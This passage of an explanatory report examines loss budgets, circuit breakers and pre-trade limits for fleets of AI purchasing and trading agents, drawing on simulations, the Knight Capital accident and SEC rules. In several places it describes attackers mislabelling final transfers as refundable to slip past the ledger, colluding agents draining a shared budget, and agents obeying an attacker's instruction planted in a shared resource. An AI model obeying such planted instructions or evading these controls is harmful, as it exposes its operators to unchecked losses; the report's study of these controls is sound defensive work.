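The stopping-distance formula accounts for the larger figure well. The unprotected fleet lost about 600,000 dollars on roughly 150 purchases, or 4,000 dollars each. It made about 2.5 purchases per tick during the burst, or 10,000 dollars of losses per tick, so the overshoot of 300,000 dollars equals about 30 ticks of buying. The overshoot was less than 50 ticks' worth because the burst lasted only 50 ticks and was already under way when losses reached the limit. The burst was over by the time the breaker tripped, so the late breaker achieved very little compared with having no breaker, which left the fleet's losses at 2.4 times the limit.

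A company could set the breaker to trip earlier, just as railway engineers place a warning signal a full braking distance ahead. With a lag of ten ticks, the fleet would lose another 100,000 dollars before halting, so the breaker would have to trip at 150,000 to keep the total loss within 250,000. With a lag of fifty ticks, a long burst could cost another 500,000 dollars, so no setting could guarantee that the loss stayed within that limit.

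### Knight Capital and limits before the trade

The same problem has caused real losses in stock markets. On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders.

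The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with 6.65 billion dollars of unwanted positions, an average of about 2.5 million dollars per second of the accident, so the account probably passed its limit almost immediately.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring program showed trades only after they happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't display the limits. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause, losing an average of about 10 million dollars a minute. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction in the same way.

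Knight's accident shows how little a limit helps when people apply it only after the trades. It isn't evidence that many agents will act alike, because it came from a fault in ordinary software.

A rule explained in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) had already required a broker's software to block an order before it reached the exchange if the order would take a customer or the broker over a preset total. One commenter had proposed counting only completed trades and blocking further orders once those passed the limit, which is how the circuit breaker in the simulation works. The SEC rejected this because exposure can build up too quickly. It does let brokers count an order at less than its full value if the order will probably never lead to a trade, provided they keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

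The rule also allows a broker to split a limit into fixed shares. A broker with a limit of 1 million dollars for a customer can allot 200,000 dollars to each of five exchanges, but may not move the unused part of one share to another exchange. This wastes some of the limit, but it works without a shared account.

Fixed shares could also be a useful fallback for agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger took only 2.6 microseconds per reservation, but it ran in one computer's memory, so a crash would have erased its records. A ledger spread over several data centres has to coordinate them, or two agents may use the same part of the budget. If the connection between the data centres failed, each could continue with a fixed share.

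### Useful work that the budget blocks

With a budget equal to the tolerated loss, the ledger allowed every ordinary purchase before the burst but only 14% of those during it. Almost none of the budget was then left, so the ledger refused ordinary purchases until the next period.

The simulation doesn't include the cost of these refusals. If the alert was right and prices did rise, most of the blocked purchases would probably have been good, and the company has to buy the same goods later at a higher price. A company that sets a budget should therefore weigh the largest loss it can bear against the profit it gives up on days when the agents are right.

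People can approve some of the refused actions. When they could approve up to 50 in each period, 93% of the purchases after the burst went ahead, and exposure was 75,000 dollars higher. The ledger records these approvals separately and doesn't raise the ordinary budget. Without a limit on approvals, a burst of purchases by agents would send a person many requests at once, which they may approve out of habit.

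An attacker who can't steal much could still block everyone else by using up the budget. At a charge of 52%, the $459,000 the colluding agents moved would use about $239,000 of the budget. Separate budgets for each workflow reduce this problem. In another test, when one workflow misbehaved, the others completed 48% of their work with a single shared budget and 89% when no workflow could use more than 60% of it.

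### When the prices are wrong

The ledger can enforce only the charges it knows about. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured what happens when those charges are too low.

| Condition | Runs that went over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | 59% |
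| The same fall, with new prices after five ticks | 39% |
| The same fall, with new prices after ten ticks | About 59% |

In all of these overruns, the ledger still shows the fleet within its budget, so nobody gets a warning. Charges that are too high are much easier to notice. With charges at four times the correct level, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value, and somebody would soon complain. When the correct charge for an action is in doubt, it is therefore better to set it too high.

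Weighting actions by type is still useful. When some purchases were refundable and others final, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much business as a limit on the face value of purchases. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

The 95th percentile, however, can miss rare disasters completely. In the previous section's example, a deletion has a 2% chance of destroying data worth 1,000 euros. The loss is zero in 98% of cases, so the 95th percentile of its loss is also zero. An agent could therefore make 100 such deletions without using any of its budget, even though, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

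Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is a better measure for such actions. The loss is 1,000 euros in two fifths of those cases and zero in the rest, so the charge is 400 euros. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that the budget would also work with this measure.

### Losses with a shared cause

The fourth row of the table is the most serious result, because the agents are honest and each price would be right on an ordinary day. The event that makes everyone buy also makes the purchases harder to reverse, for example because the supplier stops accepting cancellations. Suppose the ledger allows 14 purchases of 15,000 dollars before the burst and 18 during it. With average recovery in each period, the losses are:

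14 × 0.25 × 15,000 + 18 × 0.75 × 15,000 = 255,000 dollars

The ledger has charged 249,600 dollars and considers the fleet safe, but the company has lost more than its limit.

Raising the prices once the burst begins helps only if it happens almost instantly. At 2.5 purchases per tick, the 18 purchases that use up the budget take about seven ticks, so a detector that needs ten ticks raises the prices too late.

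Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out how often real agents would act together like this. In one benchmark, where agents serve simulated customers, agents given the same task agreed on which outside actions to take far more often than chance would explain. In the other, agents with different tasks came across an attacker's instruction in a shared resource. On average, 84% of them took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

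The first finding is less surprising than it sounds, since agents handling the same customer request should give the same refund. The second is better evidence because the agents had different jobs. But the action categories were as broad as "send" and "update", so some agents may have matched just by doing their own jobs. The study measured whether agents took the same actions, not whether they lost money together.

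Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied agents that trade shares. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. What remained was similar across models, and more so for more capable ones. If *σ²* is the variance of this remainder for one model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of *N* models is:

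(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. With the measured values of 0.021 for one model's variance and 0.010 for the second term, the average of fifty models would have a variance of about 0.0102, compared with 0.0004 if they were independent. Using models from different companies didn't clearly help. The result comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the link with capability is still uncertain.

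Agents acting alike isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, agents with accurate information moved the price closer to the true value, and more agents moved it closer still. But when every agent in an all-agent market read the same eight false comments about the share, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Some evidence suggests that agents copy each other less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a study of finance professionals with language models. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, but they began to follow the crowd when they were told to maximise profit and copying was profitable. This is reassuring about herding, which the Bank of England is testing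 for in trading agents, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The result is less relevant to the fifty purchasing agents, because they act alike from reading the same alert, not from copying each other.

### Simpler budgets, and harms without a common unit

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposed an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). When the sum of an agent's scores reaches its budget, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. In a hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each and a shared limit of 25.0. Without the shared limit, their combined total could reach 40.

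This budget is much easier to set up than a ledger that needs a loss estimate for every action. But like POLAR's reversibility scores, its scores don't measure the size of a loss. The pause also comes only after the total reaches the budget, so an agent at 4.9 could still take a fully irreversible action and end at 5.9. Sahoo partly addresses this by having agents show an operator their planned actions and the expected total in advance. The budget has not been tested experimentally.

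Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think that adding up scores is suitable for a few closely supervised agents but not for large fleets, where losses can have a shared cause. However, their own ledger also adds up its charges, and there is still no good way to set charges for losses with a shared cause.

Other proposals limit what an agent may pass on to its helpers. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority between agents, gives a helper a digital token with a spending ceiling. The check on the token doesn't track what the helper has spent so far, so the software that runs the agents has to enforce the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has such software keep six ceilings, including one for irreversible effects and one for the sensitivity of the data involved. A helper's ceilings can't be higher than those of the agent that started it.

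Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm also means that a company does not have to express every harm in money. It can estimate what a cancelled order costs, but it has no obvious way to convert leaked patient records or minutes of downtime on an emergency line into dollars. It could instead set daily limits of 250,000 dollars, 20 exposed records and five minutes of downtime, and have the ledger block any action that would exceed one of them. For some harms, such as the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis, the right limit may be zero, so that a person has to approve every such action. A single fault could use up all the limits on the same day, so each has to be low enough for the company to bear the combined losses.
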